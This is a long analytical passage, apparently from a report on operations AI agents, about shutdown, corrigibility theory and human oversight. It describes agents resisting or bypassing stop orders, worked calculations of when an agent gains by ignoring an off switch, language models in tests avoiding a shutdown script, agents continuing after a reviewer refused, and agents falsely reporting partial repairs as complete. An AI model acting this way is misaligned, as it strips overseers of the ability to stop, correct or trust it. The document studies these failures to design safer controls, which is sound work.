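People who use Kubernetes usually record how many copies of a program should be running, and Kubernetes adds or removes copies until the number matches. Suppose the retailer's engineer finds the operations agent restarting healthy jobs at one in the morning and deletes the agent's only copy. Kubernetes starts a replacement within seconds, because the recorded number is still one. To stop the agent, the engineer has to change that number to zero.

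Other loops may have their own record of what should be running:

| Loop | What it does after the engineer stops the agent | What the engineer has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | Starts a new copy | The recorded number of copies |
| A tool that copies settings from a central file | Sets the number back to one | The central file |
| The watcher | Restarts the agent when its heartbeats stop | The list of programs to restart |
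| The nightly schedule | Starts the agent again the next evening | The schedule |

If a second agent and this one monitor each other, the second agent needs the stop order too. An engineer in a hurry could easily miss one of the loops that need the order. A single stop record would be safer, provided that every loop must check it before starting anything and neither the agent nor the loops can change it. A loop that can't read the record should leave the agent off, since otherwise a failure of the record would cancel the order. The drawback is that an agent that crashes while the record is unavailable stays down until someone steps in.

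Repair loops also get many chances to make a mistake. If a loop checks every minute and misreads the record once in 1,000 checks, it has a 50% chance of restarting the agent within about 11.5 hours. The agent's start-up program could check the record again and exit if it finds a stop order. If that check is equally reliable and the two fail independently, the chance of an unwanted restart would take about 16 months to reach 50%.

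An operations agent can undo a stop order that Kubernetes would leave in place. Kubernetes runs however many copies of a job the engineer specifies, but an operations agent looks for wrong settings because they cause many of the faults it has to fix. Suppose an invoicing job is charging customers the wrong amounts, and an engineer stops it by setting its number of copies to zero. The agent finds that no invoices are going out, correctly traces this to the zero, and changes it back to one. The stop order therefore needs a label that identifies it as an order and records who gave it and why, and the agent should have no permission to change the order.

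### The duty to repair a stop button

A complete ban on touching stop mechanisms would prevent some of these mistakes, but early work on corrigibility asks for something different. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four requirements for a corrigible agent:

1. It must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help them.
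2. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, or at least tell the programmers about the fault.
4. It must preserve their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

The third requirement covers a case that a simple ban on interference misses. If the retailer's stop program hangs and the agent notices but keeps working, the agent has not disabled anything, yet nobody can stop it.

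An agent has a conflict of interest over the equipment that constrains it, and the access it needs to repair a stop button would usually let it disable the button too. A general duty to repair safety measures could also lead an agent to tamper with one that works. If a stop button keeps halting the agent's repairs, the agent may conclude that the button is faulty.

The wording of the requirement leaves room for a compromise, because it accepts a report in place of a repair. The agent could report the fault and stop making changes, while a separate program restores the approved version of the stop mechanism. Whether this meets both concerns depends on what has gone wrong:

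- **The stop program has hung.** Restoring it works, and the agent never touches the code.
- **The approved version contains a bug.** Restoring it won't help, so a person has to act on the report.
- **An engineer has just replaced the stop program.** Restoring the old version would undo a person's correction. The restoring program needs to know which version is current, and it should do nothing if it finds a newer change by an authorised person.
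- **A stop order is waiting inside the hung program.** A restart could erase the order. The system should store orders elsewhere until the agent has obeyed them, and the agent should stay idle until someone confirms that none is missing.
- **Nothing is broken.** Restarting an unchanged copy does little harm if it happens rarely.

The compromise meets the third requirement without giving the agent control of its own stop button, as long as it protects pending orders and newer changes. The report needs a separate route, as it does when a log is broken.

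It is less clear how much effort an agent should put into keeping the button working. Soares and colleagues warn against requiring an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs", because it might use up resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. The retailer could have a separate program test the stop mechanism once each evening before the jobs begin.

### When the agent has no reason to care about the button

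Soares and colleagues also tried to define corrigibility mathematically. They considered an agent that maximises a utility function, which gives each outcome a score, and asked what function would make it behave well around a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and should neither prevent nor cause the press. It should build only successors that also obey, and should otherwise pursue its normal goal, but the formal requirements do not include repairing the button.

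The obvious way to get an agent to obey a stop order is to give it one score for its work and another for shutting down when told to. If it expects 10 from working and 2 from shutting down, it gains by preventing anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If shutting down is worth 15, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving badly.

A technique called utility indifference makes the two cases equally valuable. Let U_N be the agent's score for normal work and U_S its score for shutting down properly. When someone presses the button, the agent receives U_S plus a correction:

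f = E[U_N if not pressed] − E[U_S if pressed]

Here E is the expected value given the agent's first action. With the figures above, the correction is 10 − 2 = 8, which raises the value of shutdown to 10. The agent no longer gains by changing only the chance of a press.

But this agent also has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues prove that it will choose an action that is even slightly better for its normal work, however badly that action damages its ability to shut down, because the correction compensates it for the damage. In their example, an agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site and won't accept any inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command. The retailer's agent might write a helper program for the stock job. If making the helper obey stop orders took an extra second, an indifferent agent would skip that step.

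The correction can also reward an agent for arranging its own shutdown. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. Its expected score when the button is not pressed is then 10, so the correction gives it 10 on tails as well. An operations agent scored this way could raise its score by having itself stopped whenever a repair went badly.

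*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) comes closer to the third requirement. It describes a safety layer that gives agents an incentive to protect the layer's key elements. Holtman proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile" worlds, but a hostile world may contain forces strong enough to break it.

Defining shutdown is also difficult. Soares and colleagues point out that halting heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling everything the agent has started to build could keep parts of the agent active for hours or days. An operations agent has the same problem halfway through an upgrade. The retailer could decide in advance which repairs the agent should abandon and which it should reverse, and give it two minutes to do so. After that, a separate program would end the process whether or not the agent had finished.

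### What a veto is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explores how to make an agent value its off switch. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it isn't certain what that is.

Suppose the retailer's agent is considering a repair that is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 otherwise:

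| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Repair at once | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the repair to a well-informed person who may veto it | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 | 8 |

Allowing a veto adds 4, because the person blocks the repair only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person's decision is never worse than acting alone. It is better when the agent thinks the action could help or harm, because the person's decision gives the agent information about whether the repair is a good idea.

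This reasoning fails if the stop is unrelated to the quality of the repair. Suppose a faulty network card halts one repair in five at random. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, less than the 4 the agent expects from acting at once, so the agent would do better to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a stop to a lightning strike.

An operations agent might also have to judge a signal that has already arrived. If a well-informed person sent it, the repair is bad and carrying on costs 20. If it is a glitch, the repair is still worth 4 on average. With p as the agent's probability that the signal is a glitch, it expects to gain by carrying on if

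4p > 20(1 − p)

or p > 5/6, about 83 per cent. An agent that is sure the signal is a glitch expects the full 4 from ignoring it and has no incentive left to stop.

In an earlier example, 95 of every 100 alarms about the retailer's agent were false. If the agent assumes that stop orders are equally unreliable, it will ignore them and expect to gain 2.8 on average. If only half are false, ignoring them loses 8 on average. An agent that deals with faulty signals every night could easily make this error. The retailer should therefore make stop orders hard to trigger by accident, for example by requiring a digital signature, and have the agent stop before it questions an order. A needless stop loses only 4 here, and frequent false stops are a reason to fix the signal.

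People's mistakes matter as well. If the engineer on duty vetoes a share c of bad repairs and a share e of good ones, waiting is worth

8(1 − e) − 4(1 − c)

Waiting is worth more than 4, the value of acting alone, only if c, the share of bad repairs the engineer blocks, is more than twice e, the share of good repairs the engineer blocks. A tired engineer who blocks 60 per cent of bad repairs and 10 per cent of good ones still makes waiting worth 5.6. If the engineer instead blocks 40 per cent of good repairs, the value falls to 3.2, and the agent prefers to act alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where giving the passenger an off switch would be irresponsible. In this model, an agent that rates its operators' judgement that low has no reason to defer to them.

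Designers could make the agent less certain of its own judgement, which strengthens its incentive to wait. But too much doubt makes the agent less useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions available to it. The loss could be large for an agent with full command-line access.

The game covers a single decision, and the person's choice is the agent's only source of information about what the person wants. If the agent could find out in another way, it might disable the switch, learn what the person wants and then decide for itself. Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on uncertainty. They imagined an agent that has to maximise people's internal satisfaction and isn't sure what produces it. Such an agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist being turned off by anyone trying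 to stop it from drugging people. It would have no doubt that it should maximise internal satisfaction, which is the part its programmers got wrong.

Later work relaxes some of the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and argues that the original's assumptions about both are usually unrealistic. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) cites *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) for the result that, when each side has information the other lacks, telling the person more can make the agent less willing to wait. So giving the engineer better dashboards doesn't guarantee a more deferential agent. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to many steps, but the agent's incentive to ask comes from learned rewards and is only as reliable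 as they are.

### What an agent learns from interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error could come to resist interruption even if it didn't at first. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, consider an operator who sometimes presses a red button to end a harmful series of actions. If the agent expects a reward from finishing the series, it may learn to avoid interruptions, perhaps by disabling the button. A safely interruptible agent does not learn to prevent or seek interruptions.

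Whether an agent has this property can depend on a detail of how it learns. Suppose the retailer's agent can repair a job thoroughly, for a reward of 10, or quickly, for a reward of 7. The engineer checks the thorough repairs and interrupts half of them, and an interrupted repair earns nothing.

Sarsa, a standard learning method, values each step by the action the agent actually takes next. It averages the finished and interrupted repairs and values the thorough method at 5, so the agent learns to make quick repairs that nobody interrupts. Q-learning, another standard method, values each step by the best action available next, even if an interruption prevents the agent from taking it, so the thorough method keeps its value of 10. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. Their proof holds only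 if the frequency of interruptions is limited, because an agent that never finishes a thorough repair can't learn what one is worth.

The drawback is that a safely interruptible agent learns nothing from the stop itself, whereas an agent in the off-switch game treats a stop as evidence that the repair was a bad idea. If the engineer stops the same harmful repair every night, the safely interruptible agent may keep restarting it until someone corrects its rewards or instructions.

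The result also applies only to what an agent learns from being interrupted. Yudkowsky, in *Interruptibility*, classes interruptibility as one subproblem of corrigibility. An agent that can work out in advance that a stop would leave its task unfinished can have a reason to avoid one without ever having been interrupted. Groups of agents are harder to handle because an agent can also learn from interruptions to the others. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proposes a separate definition of safe interruptibility for groups, since the single-agent definition doesn't naturally extend to them.

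### Putting obedience ahead of the task

Nayebi proves that for agents with a single reward score, no choice of score can guarantee all five of the formal conditions from 2015 in every situation of a certain kind. In these situations, the agent can shut down, tamper with its own reward or reach states that people consider catastrophic but the score doesn't. The proposed solution is to give the agent five separate objectives in order of priority:

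1. Propose each action and wait for a person's approval.
2. Keep the chance that the off switch works unchanged.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid side effects that close off future options.
5. Do the task.

The agent adds up its scores on all five, weighted so that the task can't outweigh obedience. Suppose the weights are 200, 150, 110, 100 and 1, and the task score runs from −20 to 20. If the agent acts without approval, its first score changes from +1 to −1 and it loses 400 points. It could gain at most 220 + 100 + 40 = 360 points on truthfulness, side effects and the task, so it waits for approval.

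Nayebi proves that with suitable weights, an agent's best policy is always to wait when it can, leave the switch alone and tell the truth. If the agent learns the objectives imperfectly, the upper bound on its chance of breaking these rules grows in proportion to the errors. Over many steps, the guarantee also requires that any new agent the original creates inherit the same objectives.

An agent that always waits for approval can't restart a stuck job and report it in the morning. The theorem therefore doesn't justify letting an agent act first and report afterward, which is the level of repair authority that saves operators the most time.

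The second objective also conflicts with the duty to repair, because it penalises any change in the chance that the switch works, even an improvement. Suppose the retailer's stop program has hung, so the agent gives it a 10 per cent chance of working, and a restart would raise this to 99 per cent. With the weights above, the restart would incur a penalty of 0.89 × 150 = 133.5 points. This is over three times the most the task could add to the score, so the agent would leave the switch broken.

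The objectives also don't make the agent report the fault. The truthfulness score is highest when every message the agent sends is true, which holds even if it sends none. An agent could therefore score perfectly on the first four objectives without mentioning a broken switch. Penalising only a fall in the chance would remove the obstacle to repairs. But the formula uses the agent's own estimate of that chance, so an agent that wrongly believed it was improving the switch would be free to alter it.

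The proof that people benefit from such an agent also assumes that the person will switch it off whenever the evidence suggests that acting would be worse than shutdown, which an engineer woken at three in the morning may not do. It further assumes that shutdown does no harm on average. For a task with many steps, the guarantee holds only if the worst safe outcome is worth at least as much as the best possible single step, a condition few real tasks would meet.

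Soares and colleagues had objected to adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because an agent that would still gain by resisting has a reason to look for actions the penalties don't cover. They compared such penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, when the sensible remedy is to redesign the toaster. Nayebi relies on the order of priorities to remove the gain, which leaves the ordinary problem of teaching a model to measure each objective accurately. That problem is hard. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded an agent for getting around the limits of its task.

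Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. One could build an agent that misbehaves only if some other program finishes running, and no general method can predict whether an arbitrary program will finish. Checking the finished agent for a fixed number of steps is feasible, but the owners would have to repeat the check whenever the agent repaired its own harness.

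### Tests on existing models

Current language models were not built to these designs, so their response to a stop order has to be tested. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines a test by Schlatter and colleagues in which models answered a series of questions, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, a message told the model that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions.

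They concluded that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, and that this resistance may be hard to eliminate. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that the evidence points to resistance in some situations, but argues that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions whether the findings show much about cases where both the shutdown request and the reasons for it are clear. It questions the much larger step from these tests to predicting that future systems will resist when the result would be a catastrophe, and adds that resisting shutdown may not always be undesirable.

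The test is informative about operations agents even if self-preservation played no part in the results. The shutdown script would have kept the model from reaching its next question, and most of an operations agent's work is removing obstacles of that sort. The stop order fails whether a model disables the script to finish its task or to preserve itself.

To avoid ambiguity, a stop order should name the person who gave it, give the reason and state that it takes priority over unfinished work. The retailer could then issue such orders during practice repairs and count how often the agent carries on. If the agent obeys 30 times out of 30, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent. Lowering that upper limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 trials in a row without a failure, and the trials would have to be repeated for each new version of the model.

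### What developers require of their models

Two developers have published rules on how their models should respond to shutdown. One is Microsoft AI, which released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) on 14 September. The draft covers the company's in-house MAI models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). It is 37 pages long and is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

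Microsoft's draft code bars its models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. Сизов (2026) quotes a broader clause in *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей*. It forbids the models to evade or overcome human control by any means, including deception and collusion, if doing so would prevent authorised people or systems from reliably directing, modifying or shutting them down. The code takes priority over users' preferences and over particular tasks.

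Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026) gives the highest priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight. It lets Claude act as a conscientious objector, but says Claude should not use illegitimate means to prevent an appropriate person or organisation from stopping an action or pausing the model. The constitution acknowledges that an AI with good values might want to continue if it was confident that its action was good for humanity, but still rejects undermining human control.

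A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Claude's new constitution*, objects that giving a model complicated goals of its own makes its behaviour harder to interpret. Any failure to cooperate is a clear warning if a model exists only to follow instructions, but if it may also refuse on principle, people have to work out whether a refusal reflects its values or a fault. The retailer can avoid some of this ambiguity by letting its operations agent decline a repair and explain why, while counting any attempt to continue after a stop order as a failure, whatever reason the agent gives.

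These passages from Microsoft and Anthropic prohibit resistance, but they don't require a model to repair or report a broken stop mechanism. A company that wants the third requirement of 2015 would have to add it to the agent's instructions. The rules also apply only to the model. If the model obeys a stop order but the retailer's Kubernetes settings still specify one running copy of the agent, Kubernetes will start it again.

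## What people must still be able to do

People must be able to notice when an agent is doing harm, order it to stop, and finish the repair themselves. Companies adopt operations agents partly so that engineers can do less monitoring and repair, which leaves engineers with less practice for the failures that agents can't handle.

### The debate of August 2026

Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that AI agents should answer every alarm first and call a person only when they meet something new. Tane, who is building a company on this idea, says teams set their alarms to ignore weak signs of trouble, such as a 3 per cent rise in the slowest response times, because each alarm may wake an engineer. An agent can easily check thousands of these signs. It closes false alarms with an explanation, investigates the real ones and, where it can, writes a correction with supporting evidence,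 so the engineer only has to approve or reject it.

Tane also argues that companies have little choice. Agents now write most code, so systems change constantly, and a company that investigates every failure by hand can release software only as fast as its engineers can work out what broke.

There is some evidence for the time savings. The engineer who built Anthropic's agent for failed tests used to spend about an hour on the kind of report that the agent now investigates. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) reports that showing engineers at Google an AI-written hypothesis about the cause of an incident cut the average time to contain it by 10 per cent. Google already has an agent that responds first to incidents, repairs minor ones by itself and asks for approval before critical operations.

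In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Lorin Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, expects agents to fix many incidents successfully. Hochstein argues that a control system has to be complex to deal with many different conditions. Agents are complex enough to try, but that complexity also makes their behaviour hard to predict when they fail. Hochstein cites the crash of Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as cases in which automation behaved in ways people did not expect.

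Hochstein fears an incident in which an agent tries to repair a fault it can't handle and makes matters worse. People step in only after several failed attempts. They then have to diagnose both the original fault and the effects of the repairs, perhaps while "fighting the agents", which are still making changes. Hochstein doubts that better models will remove the danger. Engineers can predict what a colleague will do because they know how people behave, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July pursued their goals in ways no reasonable colleague would.

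Reed's *The Ironies of A^2 I^2* describes a similar case on a small scale. A team was dealing with an incident in a service written in Go, a programming language it barely knew, so it asked an AI model to translate a missing feature from another language. The new code had no tests, the engineers struggled to review it, and it caused a second incident. Reed, who coordinates incident response for a living, estimates that this made the incident two to three times as long, but admits that nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise.

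Tane and Hochstein agree that some faults will be beyond the agent, but they disagree about how it will react. Tane's plan works only if the agent recognises that it is stuck and calls someone. Current agents are poor at this, and those that Fu and colleagues tested usually declared a partial repair complete. Instead of letting the agent decide when to call someone, a company can have ordinary code do so after the second failed repair or once an incident has lasted 15 minutes.

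Tane suggests trying an agent with read-only access on the team's noisiest alarm for two weeks and counting how often an engineer reaches a conclusion that the agent missed. This is an easy way to test the agent on routine work, but two weeks of a familiar alarm will include few of the faults that worry Hochstein.

Both could be right about the same company. Suppose it has 100 incidents a year, and people take an hour to fix each one. An agent fixes 95 of them in 20 minutes each, which saves about 63 hours of downtime. It would have to prolong each of the other five by more than 12 hours to cancel the gain. But one 13-hour outage may drive away more customers than dozens of short ones, so reducing total downtime doesn't settle the argument.

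### How often people had to step in

The VOID, a research group that collects public reports of software failures, has tried to measure how often people have to step in when automation fails. Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, searched more than 10,000 reports for terms such as "automation", "load balancer", "retry storm" and "self-heal", which left 459. Nash then labelled each one by the part automation played and arrived at a final set of 189.

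Each of the 189 incidents could be given any of six labels. Four were for incidents in which automation detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or formed part of the solution, and automation often played more than one of these parts. The other two were for incidents in which people had to intervene by hand and those in which automation appeared on the list of follow-up work. People had to intervene in 75 per cent of the incidents, or about 142.

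That figure doesn't measure how often automation fails overall, because the study used public incident reports, and companies rarely publish one when a program crashes and restarts before any customer notices. If automation had also dealt with 10,000 unreported faults, the share needing a person would fall from 75 to 1.4 per cent. The study also looked at automation in general, before companies widely let AI agents repair live systems.

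The selection of serious incidents for public reports matters less when planning a handover, because these are the incidents in which a company most needs its engineers. In most of them, the engineers had to act. A team should therefore prepare for faults its agent can't handle, even if it expects the agent to handle 99 in 100.

Nash later applied the same conclusion to AI, without a new count to support it. In Google's *Courtney Nash on Complex Systems*, an interview recorded at a conference for reliability engineers, Nash argues that companies will need more experts as they use more AI. A speaker on metastable failures at that conference said that the team had "stumbled upon" its solutions. Nash asked how, and was told that some very capable people had turned up and worked out what to do.

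### Losing the practice

Engineers learn to do this by dealing with failures, and automation takes most of that practice away. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the problem in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper on factories and aircraft. Designers who consider human operators unreliable automate as much of their work as possible, which leaves the operators with an arbitrary collection of difficult tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The operators also have to watch the automation and take over if it fails.

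Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting the target. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner and may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own last adjustment.

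Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often. They learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results, so classroom training can't replace practice. Yet an operator usually has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that this operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

The retailer's engineers would get little practice if the agent handled 98 per cent of faults. They now deal with one fault a night, or 365 a year. About seven of those would be left, fewer than two each for a team of four, and they would be the hardest.

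The loss of skill may not show at first. Bainbridge warned, in a passage Reed quotes, that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. The retailer's current engineers ran the jobs by hand before it adopted the agent, but their successors may never have done so.

Palcuie, the reliability engineer who has to repair Claude when it is down, raised the same worry in March 2026 and admitted to having no answer. An engineer who approves a repair that Claude found and proposed may learn nothing from it. Junior engineers lose the easy incidents that used to train them, so they may misjudge the first big one that the model can't fix. Companies give on-call duty to a small team partly because people who keep getting woken up will fix the underlying cause. Senior engineers lose that incentive if an agent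 deals with the alarm every night.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues take the opposite view. They call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills artificially when people can no longer do the work at the necessary scale, and want engineers to design the limits within which agents operate. They are right that nobody needs to practise restarting thousands of jobs by hand. But engineers should still know how the system works and how to change it, because Google's own agent passes an incident to an engineer when it can't find the cause.

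### Four hundred approvals a day

Asking engineers to approve each repair keeps them in practice and prevents harm only if they have time to think about what they approve. Suppose a larger company's agents propose 400 repairs a day, and each takes 90 seconds to read carefully. Reading them all would take ten hours.

| Time for reviews each day | Time per proposal if someone reads all 400 | Proposals someone can read carefully |
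|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 90 seconds | 400 |
| 8 hours | 72 seconds | 320 |
| 2 hours | 18 seconds | 80 |

Even someone who spends a whole shift reviewing repairs has to hurry. A reviewer with only two hours must either skim or leave 320 repairs waiting, and an outage creates strong pressure to skim.

Users of AI agents already behave this way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions had gone through automatically. Some users had switched off the prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, it might show a command that runs a harmless-looking set-up script, but not what the script would do.

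*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the commercial agents it reviewed relied heavily on users to approve actions, which creates a high risk that people will ignore warnings or grant too much permission. Often the only alternative was a language model that approved actions for users and gave them little or no control. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites tests with deliberately ambiguous requests, in which automated reviewers let through some actions that went beyond what the user had asked for.

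These findings come from people using general-purpose agents, mostly for software work. An engineer approving a change to a live service has more reason to be careful, but may also be tired and short of time.

Skimming also makes the record of approvals less reliable, and Microsoft advises customers to rely on that record when they extend an agent's authority. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than from growing trust. If an engineer has approved 200 restarts in a row without reading the requests, those approvals are almost no evidence of whether the restarts were safe.

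The company could test its reviewers by mixing in some repair proposals that it knows are bad and that the agent cannot carry out. If reviewers approve six of 20 bad proposals, they are probably missing a large share of real mistakes too, and their approvals are a poor reason to give the agent more freedom.

The way an agent presents a proposal also matters. Reed describes an experiment in which nurses performed 53 to 67 per cent better with AI help when its predictions were most accurate, but 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. The nurses coped better with the AI's errors when it explained the evidence without recommending a conclusion. An engineer might likewise judge a repair better if the measurements and a forecast of the repair's effects came before the agent's recommendation. That favours Tane's demand for evidence, but reading the evidence accounts for the 90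 seconds.

Refusing a request doesn't necessarily stop the agent either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued another way, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. A refusal therefore has to block the result the reviewer objected to, not only the command on the screen.

### What a handover needs

Engineers who have to take over, as in Hochstein's scenario, first need one control that freezes all automatic repair, because they can't diagnose a system that keeps changing. Google's engineers have a "Red Button" that pauses every agent action in progress and blocks new ones. They can also use it to withdraw the agents' permission to act without approval. One control is enough because Google's agents can't change live systems directly and must send each repair to a separate program, which checks it and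 carries it out. An agent with its own command-line access could keep making changes after engineers pressed the button.

The retailer's freeze would also have to cover the watcher and any Kubernetes settings that might reverse an engineer's work. In October 2025, AWS's engineers had to switch off or slow down several automatic processes separately. A freeze should stop the repair loops but leave the jobs running. Engineers should be able to turn the loops back on one at a time, since some can't safely stay off for long.

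Engineers need a record of every attempted repair to separate the original fault from the effects of the agent's changes. If the agent has made eight changes and nobody knows which are still in place, the system could be in any of 2⁸ = 256 combinations. A useful record gives the time and exact command for each change, measurements from before and after, and whether the agent reversed it. It also includes failed and abandoned attempts.

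When Google's agent hands an incident over to an engineer, it posts the history of its investigation to the incident page so the engineer doesn't have to start again. That history may contain the mistaken diagnosis that caused the trouble, so a separate program should record the commands the agent ran, and engineers should read that record before the agent's explanation.

They also need a way into the system that doesn't pass through the agent. If the retailer's engineers normally ask the agent to fetch logs and run commands, they lose those tools when they stop it. They need their own accounts and a command line that works when the agent, the model behind it and the model's supplier are all unavailable. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require agents to have identities separate from those of people. Separate identities show who did what and let a team cancel the agent's access without cancelling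 anyone else's. If an agent borrows an engineer's permissions, as Kiro did at AWS, cutting it off could lock out the engineer too.

None of this helps people who have forgotten how to use it, so the team has to practise without the agent. Reed recommends simulations and "game days", on which a team deliberately causes a failure and responds to it. The retailer could also switch off the agent's repairs for one night a month. At one fault a night, each member of a team of four would handle about three faults a year, on top of the hard ones the agent passes to them. Some repairs would take longer on those nights, so the retailer should avoid the end of the month, when a late invoice costs most.

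Tests need to go beyond ordinary faults, because in Hochstein's scenario the engineers inherit a system that the agent has already altered. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) describes research that recommends testing people and AI together, including when the AI performs badly. In a test copy of its system, the retailer could introduce a fault, let the agent make several wrong repairs and then call an engineer who has seen none of this. The team would measure how long the engineer takes to freeze the repairs, find out what the agent changed and get the invoices going out correctly again.

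## Where repair authority should stop

Practising a handover prepares a team for the repairs its agent gets wrong. The team can also prevent some of these mistakes by deciding in advance which repairs the agent may make alone. Some companies and government agencies want agents to have broad authority so that they can act quickly, others would vary the authority with the risk of each action, and others would let agents only propose repairs.

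### Three positions

Microsoft makes the fullest case for broad authority in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, which Sanchit Mehta, an engineering manager there, published in August 2026 after the company had run Azure SRE Agent in production for a year. Microsoft argues that if an agent needs approval for every meaningful action, a person is still "operating the system one click at a time", and the agent has changed the interface without removing the work.

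To make many more kinds of actions safe enough to run unattended, the company puts the controls where the agent can't reach them. The agent can act freely inside an isolated virtual machine. Software outside the machine decides what the agent may connect to and adds a credential to each permitted request, so the agent never holds a credential it could keep or misuse. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) adds that involving a person can make the result worse if the information is too complex for that person to follow.

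Even Microsoft keeps human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences. According to the article, the agent can currently read freely, but it waits for approval before any change and can't delete anything. Microsoft's documentation describes a less strict setup, in which customers can choose autonomous mode.

Security agencies prefer to grade authority by risk. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries wrote together, advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also says a person should approve any action where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as a system reset or the deletion of critical records.

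The argument for grading is that restarts and deletions differ too much for one rule to suit both. Requiring approval for both would mean waking an engineer for every stuck job, while requiring it for neither would let an agent erase a database. The agencies also want designers or operators to decide which actions need approval. Feng and colleagues explain that the agent shouldn't decide this because it may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential.

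The agencies are more cautious than most supporters of grading and would use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that organisations should start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before giving an agent more autonomy and privileges.

At first, AWS's operations agent could only propose repairs. In one AWS walkthrough, the agent passes its repair plan to Kiro, the company's coding tool, which writes the change and submits it for review. A developer approves it, and the usual release process installs it. The agent can now make some changes itself, but AWS still describes them as "operator-approved".

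The case for this position is that diagnosis brings much of the benefit with little of the risk. Amazon's advertising teams were resolving incidents faster before any agent installed fixes for them. According to AWS, 86 per cent of their tickets received an automatic diagnosis.

Many companies let their agents do only a little work before a person steps in. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed teams that had agents in use or on trial in 2025. It found that 68 per cent of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and that 66 per cent could take minutes or longer to respond. Most of those agents did office work in the background, however, where a delay of a few minutes matters less than it does during an outage. People also need to review an agent's proposals carefully. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and autonomy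 scales, warns that people may rely too heavily even on agents with little autonomy.

### Levels of autonomy

Several published scales describe the steps between proposing a repair and making it alone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. ARC uses the five levels of Feng and colleagues and requires stricter controls at higher levels.

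Feng and colleagues define each level by the role left to the user, while *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines levels by what the agent may do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) also considers what happens when the agent can't continue.

| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization*: what the agent may do | Hsu and colleagues: the person's part |
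|---|---|---|---|
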